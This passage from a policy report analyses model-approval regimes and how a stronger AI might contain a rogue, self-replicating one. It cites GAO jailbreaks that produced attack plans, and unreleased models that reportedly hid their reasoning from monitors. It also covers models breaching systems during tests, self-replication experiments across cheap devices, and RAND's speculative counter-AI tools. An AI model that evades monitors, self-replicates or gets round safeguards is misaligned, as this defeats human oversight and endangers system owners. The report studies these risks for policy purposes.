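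The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself, including by accessing the source code, if its information is insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

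This resembles what the Commerce Department did to Fable more than what a licensing authority does. The main difference is that the European power rests on a statute about AI, which gives developers a right to be heard before they are fined. The power is weak as a precaution because a dangerous model may have been in use for weeks before the Commission has gathered enough evidence to act.

The Act is even weaker on internal models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. According to Recital 97, a model used purely for a company's internal processes generally does not count as on the market either, as long as it is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer preparing to sell a model has some duties before launch, such as notifying the Commission, but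 a developer that never intends to sell can keep a powerful system largely outside the Act.

### Five sources of danger

A dangerous model can be one that a developer hosts and sells, one that it keeps internal, an open-weight model, a stolen copy or a foreign model. These categories overlap, since Kimi K3, for example, is both open-weight and, to an American, foreign. The existing systems treat them very differently:

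| Source of danger | American framework | Chinese measures | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released hosted model | Voluntary review before release | Assessment and filing before launch | The Commission can seek its withdrawal |
| Internal model | Only if the developer submits it | Outside the measures | Mostly outside the Act |
| Open-weight model | Excluded | Covers public services that use it, but not the files | Covered, but downloaded copies remain |
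| Stolen weights | Secure storage during the review | No hold on the thief | Developers must guard against theft |
| Foreign model | No effect unless the developer volunteers | The state can block foreign services | Covered if offered in the EU |

A ban on unapproved models would be stricter than the American framework and broader than the Chinese measures, but it would work much better against some of these dangers than others.

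Approved-only access is strongest for hosted models, because the developer controls every copy and customers cannot use the model until the developer turns it on. A limit can also take effect quickly. In June, Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the shutdown the same day. A government could also find out fairly easily whether a large company was selling an unapproved model. It is still uncertain whether the approval test would identify the dangerous models.

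A rule about which models the public may use does not cover internal models that have never been offered to the public. The July attack is the clearest example. OpenAI could have fully complied with an approved-only rule and still run the same test with the same result. Only requiring approval to train or test the internal model could have helped, and that is a much more intrusive kind of regulation.

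Internal models may also be the hardest to control. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had hidden how they reached their answers or given explanations designed to satisfy human monitors. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the sources said that controlling the systems during tests had become difficult and sometimes impossible. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that employees were debating whether to release these models, keep them for internal use or stop developing them.

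Anonymous sources cannot establish how common this conduct is, and employees who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. But the debate they describe shows a problem with approved-only access. If a government refuses to approve a model, the developer may well keep it for internal use and have it work on research or the company's own software. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Toh (2026), writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

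Defenders of approved-only access can answer that a model is less dangerous with a few hundred users inside one company than with a hundred million outside it. This is surely right for misuse, because most people who might want to misuse the model would have no access, but it is less clear for loss of control. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July, and a developer can start that many runs without any customers. Employees may also give an internal model permissions that no customer would have, such as access to the company's code or to the systems that train its successors.

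Requiring approval before release could bring some precautions inside the company, because the American framework's storage rules and access logs would apply for up to 30 days while the model was still unreleased. But officials wanted versions close to release, and the worrying conduct at OpenAI began in training runs in May. A month of precautions at the end of development would miss most of the time when a developer is learning what its model does.

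A government could require approval before a developer publishes a model's weights, and this might work well for domestic companies. The current American framework examines closed models but exempts open ones, even though a developer can't switch off an open model after publishing its weights.

The exemption matters because open-weight models trail the best closed models by only about four months on average, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. On this estimate, if a developer finished a model in January and the government refused to approve it, anyone could probably download a model of similar general ability by May. A 30-day review that ended in approval would use up about a quarter of the lead. The June restrictions were shorter than this gap, but if a closed model were banned for good, people would soon be able to get a similar one elsewhere.

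The four-month gap is an average, and it varies a good deal. Kimi K3 appeared five weeks after the directive against Fable, and it matched or beat both Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. On other tasks the gap may be much wider than four months, and doing well on a general benchmark does not prove that a model can run a long attack. Open models may also be catching up partly by training on the output of closed ones. If so, limiting access to the closed models could lengthen the lag, a benefit of the rule that would not show up in a comparison of release dates.

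Testing models early would be useful even if the government could not delay their open-weight equivalents. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after release, the government could have up to seven months' notice of what criminals will soon be able to do, and could use that time to get software repaired. This is a good argument for testing models early and telling defenders the results, but such testing does not require a ban.

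A thief would not seek permission to use a stolen model, so restricting access to approved models could only help indirectly, by making secure storage a condition of approval or by having cloud companies refuse to run unapproved models. Neither measure would stop a foreign intelligence service with its own data centres. A 2024 RAND study on securing model weights identified 38 distinct kinds of attack that could lead to theft.

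Restricting who receives a model is not enough if the recipients get the weights themselves. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Hosted access avoids this kind of leak. Approved customers of Mythos and Sol, for example, could use the models without holding a copy. But if a government collected unreleased models to test on its own computers, it would create another place they could be stolen from.

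A government can forbid its residents to use an unapproved foreign model, and it can order cloud companies and app stores not to offer it. These steps would reduce accidents among firms that obey the law. They might also hinder some criminals from using large models, which need expensive hardware that many people rent. They would not stop an attacker in another country, who can reach American computers over the internet but isn't bound by American rules about which models to use.

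The June restrictions did the opposite, keeping foreigners away from American models. That would make sense if American models were much more dangerous than any others, but Stamos objected that they were not. A government worried about foreign models would need an agreement with the countries where developers train them. Even China, which has an approval system and long experience of blocking websites, has approved services for the Chinese public while its companies publish weights for everybody else.

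### What an approval test would have to catch

Even for hosted models, a list of approved systems is only as good as the test for getting on it. In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO published the results in November in *Artificial Intelligence*. The investigators tested two of the chatbots with a scenario meant to cause mass casualties and the other two with an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. The requests set off safeguards on all four, but the investigators got round these with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours.

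GAO was concerned that the chatbots had combined existing information into viable plans within hours, when the work might otherwise take weeks or months. The investigators used research, surveillance and experts to check what they safely could. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they also drew on outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details had come from ChatGPT.

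The test is strong evidence that safeguards on widely used products failed against a determined user within a day, but it does not show how often an ordinary person would succeed. There were too few trials for statistical significance, and the chatbots can't be ranked because they faced different scenarios. GAO also did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so it is hard to say how much danger the models added. GAO told Anthropic that such a comparison would be useful but outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

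The American approval process would probably have missed this, because Trump's order provides for a benchmark of hacking ability and neither of GAO's scenarios was mainly about hacking. A low score on that benchmark would not show how much a model would help someone plan a bombing. The Chinese test scores answers to a fixed set of questions, which shows how a model responds to a request it should refuse, but not whether it keeps refusing when someone persists, as GAO's investigators did.

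A useful approval test would therefore need skilled people to spend many hours trying to get past the safeguards. It would also need a comparison group working without the model, so that examiners did not reject a model for giving information available in any library. Examiners would have to review whole conversations, because requests that each seem innocent can add up to a harmful plan. They would also have to test models with tools and on long tasks to assess the risk of loss of control.

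Even a thorough test can miss rare failures. If examiners make n independent attempts to break a model and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 failed attempts, the rate could still be as high as one in a thousand. If the model then has 100 million users and 1% of them each make one serious attempt, as many as a thousand of those million attempts could succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and users would increase the number of successes by sharing whatever worked. Anthropic says that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch, but Amazon found its narrow jailbreak within days of the release.

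An approval would also go out of date. GAO tested the consumer models of that spring, which were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). The companies say they have strengthened their safeguards since then. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and generally got more refusals and safer answers. This is encouraging but rather weak evidence, because OpenAI ran the check itself, and a real attacker whose old requests failed would try new ones. If each new version needed the kind of test described above, a regulator would have to employ a great many testers or leave people using the older, less safe version while they waited.

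GAO's findings may still lead to mandatory testing. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the experiment and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has promised an early hearing on AI risks and raised the possibility of requiring tests before release. Whether such tests would do much to prevent misuse depends on their design. The experiment gives her good reason to want stronger safeguards, but it also shows that a testing law would have to require much more than a single benchmark run.

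### What would settle the question

The case for approved-only access depends mainly on what share of serious harm comes from models that the public can use and a government could withhold, and what share of that harm an approval test would prevent. If hosted public models caused 40% of the harm and testing prevented half of it, the rule would prevent 20% of the total, before accounting for defenders losing access to useful tools.

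Nobody has reliable figures for either. A public register of serious incidents would provide the first if it recorded which model was responsible, whether its developer had released it, and who was running it. The known breaches in which models exceeded their instructions have so far come from developers' own tests, which is evidence against the rule as a way to prevent loss of control. Repeated cases of customers losing control of newly released models would change that assessment. The evidence on misuse is less clear because reports of AI-assisted attacks often do not identify the model.

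The second quantity would be easier to measure. Examiners could apply a proposed approval test to older models without being told how those models later behaved, then compare the results with what happened after release. If most of the models that later caused serious trouble failed the test and most of the others passed, the test would be worth having for hosted models. It would be worth much less if attackers could switch to an equally capable open-weight model, so researchers would need to repeat Epoch's comparison on the dangerous tasks themselves. Restricting closed models would be valuable if open-weight models trailed them by two years on those tasks, but nearly pointless if the gap were a few weeks.

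## How a stronger model would pursue a rogue one

Limits on access do little about stolen weights, foreign models and open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so the case for using a stronger model to contain a dangerous one is strongest if one of these begins to spread by itself. No government or company is known to have used one model to pursue another across other people's machines, so any account of how this would work has to draw on ordinary incident response, past computer worms and some speculative research.

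### The stages of a pursuit

Most of the work would look more like what Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July than like a chase. Responders would have to detect the rogue model, work out which model it is and who was running it, and locate its copies. Then they would revoke the passwords and cut off the computing power it was using, repair the weaknesses that let it in, remove the copies, and verify that they were gone. An AI model could help at every stage. The main distinction is between work that the machines' owners have agreed to and work that involves entering machines without their owners' agreement.

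| Stage | With the owner's consent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Search the owner's records for odd activity | Infer an infection from traffic seen outside |
| Attribute | Compare evidence that victims share | Enter a suspected source to look for evidence |
| Locate copies | Scan the owner's machines | Probe or enter strangers' machines |
| Cut off access | Cancel passwords, suspend cloud accounts | Disable a hijacked machine remotely |
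| Repair | Install fixes the owner has approved | Change the software on someone else's machine |
| Remove | Wipe the machine and restore it | Delete files remotely |
| Verify | Check the machine again later | Enter it again |

The dispute over escalation is about a model that enters machines whose owners have not agreed, often because they don't know about the infection. A model that works only with consent is an incident-response tool, and few people object to those.

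Detection failed repeatedly in 2026, and improving it would not have required a model that breaks into systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own tests and found that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. Models are already good at reading huge numbers of records for signs of trouble.

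Attribution matters most when other countries are involved. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which people playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and correct attribution emerged as a key need. A government that blamed the wrong country could start a conflict or send its pursuing model to search for the wrong files. In July, Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind a real attack, even though it had thousands of records of it.

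Copies of a smaller model are harder to locate. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. A model with 26 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up only 13 gigabytes, about as much as a few films, and hardly anybody monitors a home network.

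An agent might not need to move any weights. *Personality self replicators* points out that OpenClaw and similar frameworks for running agents over long periods define an agent in text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could copy those files to a new machine and keep using a model hosted elsewhere. A search for large weight files would miss the agent, but the company hosting the model could stop it by closing the right account.

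Responders would have to choose when to start cutting off access. Canceling one stolen password as soon as they find it may alert a rogue model that still holds ten others, but waiting until they have found them all gives the model longer to spread. They should also fix the security hole in each machine before or while they remove the copy on it, because otherwise the rogue model can come back through the same hole.

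The stronger model might never finish verifying that every copy of the rogue model is gone, because a machine that shows no sign of it may still hold a stored copy that nobody is running. OpenAI overlooked a version of its own model on its own computers, and a pursuer searching strangers' machines would have much less information. Containing the rogue model is therefore a more realistic aim than eradicating it.

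### RAND's two speculative tools

Vermeer's RAND study of last resorts describes two kinds of AI that a government might release against a rogue model that had spread worldwide. He calls both "tool AI", meaning narrow models with little or no agency.

Digital vermin would be programs that copy themselves onto the machines where the rogue model is running and use up the processor time it needs. Vermeer compares this to releasing a pest into an ecosystem that a new species is taking over. He credits the idea to his colleague Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from simulations into real computers. The nearest existing thing is cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, but the vermin would do useless calculations instead.

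Digital vermin would need enough hacking skill to get into new systems and stay there. They would also have to modify themselves to run on unfamiliar machines and to compete with the rogue model, which might learn to eliminate them. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could get their computers back afterwards. Vermeer treats the switch as optional because the rogue model might find and use it, and because recovering the computers might have to wait in a real emergency.

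This is a large concession, because software that copies itself, changes itself and has no kill switch could easily become a second rogue system. Digital vermin would also stop whatever a machine's owner was doing with it, because they use up its processor. On a hospital's server, for example, they would obstruct the hospital as well as the rogue model.

Hunter/killer AI would move between infected systems and remove the rogue model from each. It would need to match the rogue model's hacking skill and be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts. It would also have to stay under human control or share human aims, and Vermeer doubts that an AI strong enough to win could do either. The label "tool AI" fits it poorly, since hunting an opponent across unfamiliar networks seems to require considerable agency.

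Vermeer thinks hunter/killer AI might have one important advantage, which is more computing power. A rogue model would have to steal computing power from scattered devices while their owners tried to stop it, whereas the government could give its own model whole data centres. He suggests this might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the government's model under control, provided that more computing power makes a model more capable.

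More computing power would help a pursuer study captured copies, search for flaws and plan many operations at once, but it might not get the pursuer into a machine. Vermeer mentions, in discussing the vermin, that a rogue model might have closed the weaknesses on the machines it controls. Criminals' malware sometimes does this to keep rivals out. The pursuer would then need another way in, or the owner's help.

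Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown, though still highly speculative. He also suggests that a government could send in the AI tools first and then cut the internet to limit the rogue model's further spread. That order would at least give the tools working networks for a while.

### Anthropic's experiments with self-replication

The difficulty of pursuing a rogue model would depend on what the model can do, which researchers have started to measure. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of tests that divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's systems (which an open-weight model would not need to do), installing the model on new computers, and staying there for a long time. They found that five leading models were not yet a credible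 threat but could do many of the parts and were improving rapidly.

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might soon manage the rest of self-replication without a data centre. They reported experiments on computing power, installation and the full replication cycle.

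The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, for about $55 each, to test whether cheap devices could supply the computing power. A Chinese account, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), gives much of the detail. Each box had only four gigabytes of memory, so the researchers divided Google's Gemma model, which has 26 billion parameters, among all 15. Each box ran two of the model's layers, the successive steps of its calculation, and passed the result on. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 43 minutes. The researchers had set up the boxes themselves, so the experiment showed that the hardware could run a model but did not test whether a model could take over the hardware.

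Installation is difficult because devices have different processors, operating systems and drivers. Zhou and Freeman had Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, try to get another small model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. Copies could leave notes for later copies about what had gone wrong, which raised the success rate from 45% to up to 84%, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

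To test the whole cycle, Zhou and Freeman built an isolated network of eight cloud machines. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to investigate the July attack, had to find the machines, get in, install a model with eight billion parameters and continue from there. It took over all eight machines in four of five runs, and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested completed the cycle. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026.

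The test was much easier than a real attack. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan article critical of Anthropic, getting into each machine was trivial because the researchers had left network ports open, and they called the result an "upper bound on real-world success". The target machines were too small to hold GLM-5.2, so the researchers hosted it elsewhere, and it gave each machine it captured a small Llama model instead. This means that the model doing the hacking never copied itself. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

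A separate experiment at the University of Toronto partly addresses the limitation created by the open ports. Researchers there built a worm, a program that spreads between computers without human help, around a free language model that needs only one graphics processor. The worm looked for real software flaws and reused passwords in a simulated company network, and it gained control of 27 of the 33 machines in seven days, according to CyberMaterial's *AI powered worm prototype spreads*. It spread more slowly than the July agents, but the test was more realistic than Anthropic's.

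Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms for more than 20 years, disputes the word "self-replicating". He says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that a model split across many devices isn't copying itself the way a worm does. He expects a real AI botnet to put a small coordinating program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere. He also thinks the change will mainly be that AI, rather than people, does the work of building botnets. Mirai, a botnet that disrupted much of the internet in 2016, already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new type of processor.

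Bailey's version would be easier to contain than a network of complete copies, because responders could concentrate on the machines that send the instructions. The Toronto worm has a similar weakness. According to CleverHans Lab, which built it, infected devices too weak to run the model send their queries to captured machines with graphics processors. If responders found and cleaned those machines, the weaker devices would have no model to query until the worm captured another machine that could run it.

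Even a network of TV boxes might be fragile. Suppose a model runs on groups of 15 boxes, and each group needs all of its boxes and has no spares. If responders disabled a random 8% of the boxes, about 71% of the groups would lose at least one and stop working (1 − 0.92¹⁵). The surviving boxes could form new groups, but regrouping would take time and create traffic that responders might notice.

The figures also support Vermeer's point about data centres. Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of such TV boxes, had about two million devices at its peak. Zhou and Freeman estimated that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, but that together they would produce only as much output as about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI's Colossus data centre opened in 2024 with roughly 100,000 of those chips. A government with one such centre would have about 2,500 times as much computing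 power as the whole botnet.

Much of the work wouldn't require a more capable model. The remedies Anthropic suggests have been used before. Internet providers could tell customers about an infection and restrict them to a short list of safe websites, as some did against Mirai. Governments could ban easily guessed default passwords, as the United Kingdom has. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers' advice to harden systems but also to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay". They evidently don't expect anyone to remove every copy.

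### Amodei's forecast and its critics

A month earlier, in his essay calling for AI development to slow, Dario Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", as quoted in NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay appeared in September 2026, so he meant the period from about March to September 2027.

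Amodei was extrapolating from the attack on Hugging Face. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he thought a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. He was forecasting what a swarm could do if nobody improved the safeguards, and he gave few details of how it would happen.

Several security professionals found the scenario implausible. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who considers taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, calls the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complains that people can invent any plot if they don't have to show how it would happen.

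Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made a more specific objection about resources. A traditional botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and something to run it on, which Lee calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can watch them and cut them off. If they use an open one, somebody has to pay for the computing power.

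Zhou and Freeman's experiment with the TV boxes partly answers Lee's point, because hijacked devices would supply free computing power, though very little of it. An agent that takes 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens could not carry out an attack as fast as July's. An agent running on a botnet of powerful machines could work much faster, but owners are more likely to notice when someone else is using an expensive machine.

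Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's research, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in the subject, since it sells closed models and its research concerned open ones. It also filed to sell shares to the public soon afterwards. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider after the year's incidents, but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

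Amodei's forecast is weakest where it says "entire internet". Kimwolf controlled only about one in ten thousand of the world's roughly 20 billion connected devices. But a swarm could do great harm without controlling most devices. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect.

Worms that people release deliberately could also cause enough damage to justify preparing for a large clean-up. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* describes a 2025 pilot survey in which cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the damage from worms if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite hacking tools. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median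 estimate of total expected damage from worms rose to tens of billions of dollars a year. That total is well below Amodei's figure, and the assumption may not hold, but damage on this scale would not require a rogue model.

### A race between spreading and removal

A hypothetical example shows why the speed of removal matters so much. Suppose a rogue model is running on 10,000 machines and the number doubles every 12 hours, which is growth of about 5.8% an hour. If a pursuing model removes a fixed fraction r of the copies each hour, the number of infected machines after t hours is 10,000 × e^((0.058 − r)t).

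| Copies removed each hour | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The number doubles every 12 hours |
| 4% | It doubles about every 39 hours |
| 6% | It falls, but takes nearly six months to reach a single machine |
| 8% | It halves about every 31 hours and reaches a single machine in about 17 days |

Removing 4% of the rogue model's machines an hour only slows its spread. The number of machines falls only if the pursuer removes more than 5.8% an hour, and just above that point a slightly higher rate shortens the pursuit by months. A pursuer that starts 24 hours late faces 40,000 machines and, at 8% an hour, needs about two and a half extra days to finish.

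A doubling time of twelve hours is probably too fast for the systems researchers have built so far. If the Toronto worm began on one machine, it doubled about every 35 hours on average, and the pursuer would have to remove only about 2% of copies an hour to get ahead of it. Zhou and Freeman expect a network of cheap devices to take days to double. If it took three days, removing about 1% of copies an hour would be enough to stop the growth. People and internet providers might manage that with ordinary tools, so the case for sending a stronger model after a rogue one is weaker the more slowly the rogue model spreads.

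Above all, the example assumes that a machine stays clean once the pursuer has cleaned it. If the rogue model immediately retook half of the cleaned machines, removing 8% an hour would be no better than removing 4%, and the infection would grow. The pursuer would therefore have to repair machines as well as clean them, although repairs are slower and more likely to break something.

The example also assumes that the rogue model doesn't adapt. A capable one would learn how the pursuer gets in, fix those weaknesses and hide some inactive copies. The removal rate would then fall as the pursuer ran out of easy targets. If the pursuer stopped with 100 copies left, the model could be back on 10,000 machines in about 80 hours. However, the example is too pessimistic in ignoring the limited supply of vulnerable machines. Even without a pursuer, the spread would slow as the model ran out of new ones.

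### The worm that removed another worm

Someone tried a crude version of pursuit in 2003. On 11 August, a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had published a fix in July, but many people had not installed it. A week after Blaster appeared, an unknown programmer released another worm, Welchia, which entered machines through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's fix, restarted the computer and searched for more machines to enter. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

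On large networks, Welchia did more harm than Blaster had, because it sent out huge numbers of small test messages to find new machines. Its design was sensible on paper, since it combined removal with repair and had an expiry date. The worm disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the intranet that served the US Navy and Marine Corps. For several hours in September, it shut down the State Department's system for checking visa applicants.

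Welchia was a simple program with fixed rules, and a capable model could avoid some of its mistakes. The model could search more slowly on a busy network, test a repair before installing it, and leave a machine alone if restarting it would be dangerous. But each precaution would reduce the number of machines it could clean in an hour. If the number of copies of the rogue model were doubling every 12 hours, the authorities would be under pressure to drop the precautions.

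Owners also had no reason to trust Welchia, which broke into their machines, changed them and restarted them without permission. Security companies treated it as another infection and published tools to remove it. A pursuing model would meet the same resistance unless owners knew it was coming and could confirm it was genuine. A government that could give owners this information could also ask them to clean the machines themselves, which would be safer. Many owners of a $55 TV box would ignore the request, and a pursuer would have the most reason to enter those devices without permission.

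## Whether the stronger model would win and stay under control

A pursuing model would have to be capable enough to beat a rogue model and obedient enough to stop when people told it to. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. A rogue model with few limits can change its methods as soon as something attacks it, so a pursuer probably needs similar independence to keep up. But a model that picks its own methods, breaks into strangers' computers and stays there has most of the abilities that made the rogue model dangerous. If people restrict the pursuer enough to be sure it will obey them, it may lose to the rogue model.

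Vermeer offers this as a possibility, without experimental evidence. The dilemma is also less absolute than it sounds, because the pursuer can be given more or less independence. Some extra independence may greatly improve its chance of winning, while the risk of losing control stays low up to a point and then climbs. If so, a middle range would be useful, but nobody has measured where it lies.

### Ways around the dilemma

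Vermeer himself replies that the government would have more computing power. It could also use that power to supervise its pursuer. OpenAI's monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored, so a government with thousands of times the rogue model's resources could have several other models examine every step its pursuer proposed. Vermeer considers pairing a pursuer with guardrail AI in roughly this way, but he thinks the guardrails might restrict the pursuer too much for it to compete. More chips would let the government run more checks at once, but the pursuer would still have to wait for each check to finish.

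Another reply is to use narrow tools. A program that recognises one model's files and deletes them needs no goals or plans, and people can test it thoroughly because it can do so little. Antivirus software already works like this. Such a tool would be enough against a rogue model whose files stayed the same and were stored on machines whose owners had agreed to a scan. It would probably fail against a model that altered its own files or blocked access to the machines it controlled, because getting past an unfamiliar defence seems to take general problem-solving.

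The most cautious version would limit the pursuer to analysis. It would study captured copies, work out where others are likely to be and suggest how to remove them, and people would take every action, which would be slower. In the earlier example of a rogue model on 10,000 machines, doubling every 12 hours, responders have to remove more than 580 copies an hour to make the number fall. If a person needs five minutes to review and approve each removal, that takes about 50 people working at once. If the model has spread to a million machines, it takes nearly 5,000 people. Human approval is practical early in an outbreak or against a slow one, and much less so later. People could approve removals in batches, such as all the machines of one company, but then one mistaken approval would affect many machines.

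### What a lead in capability is worth

Some defenders already have stronger models than the public does. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme give selected organisations access to the companies' best hacking models, mainly to find and repair software flaws before attackers use them. These repairs leave a rogue model fewer ways to spread. But repairing software does not involve an opponent that fights back, so even a long list of repaired flaws would not show that the same models could defeat one.

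Zero Energy provides better evidence that a lead matters. The UK AI Security Institute built this simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a model had to gain administrator control of the part of the network that held the company's research. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run.

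The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Sol looks much smaller on other tests. On ExploitGym, OpenAI reports a success rate of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for Sol. That is a lead of 12 percentage points, yet on another test GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time and Sol never did. An official choosing a model to contain a dangerous one therefore could not easily tell from a benchmark how large its advantage would be in practice.

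The Astra models succeeded at Zero Energy by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools. This suggests that breaking into a well-defended network takes general ability, which weakens the case for narrow tools. The process was also slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, long enough for a rogue model that doubles every 12 hours to reach about two and a half times its original size. But a government could run thousands of copies in parallel, at a median cost of $168 per network, and most hijacked machines would be much easier to enter than Zero Energy.

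The test's main weakness as evidence about a pursuit is that no person or AI responded to the intrusion, though the network ran automatic protection software. A configuration error also started the models further inside than the institute had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. In a pursuit, a rogue model that controlled a network would take that team's role, defending the network against the stronger model.

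A newer model may also have a bigger advantage in some parts of the job than in others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, compared with 85% for Sol, but on evasion it scored 52% to Sol's 51%. The newer model might therefore have almost no advantage if it had to pursue a target without being noticed. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets.

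Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how general ability translates into success when one model tries to get past another. They had language models play four games, each with a Guard and a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge has to pick the right side after two models have argued for opposite answers.
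- In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program in which the Houdini may have hidden a malicious function.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)). A Guard 400 points ahead therefore wins about 10 games in 11. Each rating applies to a particular game and role, and the ratings don't rise at the same rate as general ability. In Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. The researchers also expect a ceiling in some tasks, since two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much more intelligent. Finding a copy of a model on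 a disconnected disk may be such a task.

Their best-known results are about a weaker Guard overseeing a stronger Houdini. The researchers allowed for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model helps to check a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check the next. They estimated that, even with the best number of steps, oversight across a gap of 400 points in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time.

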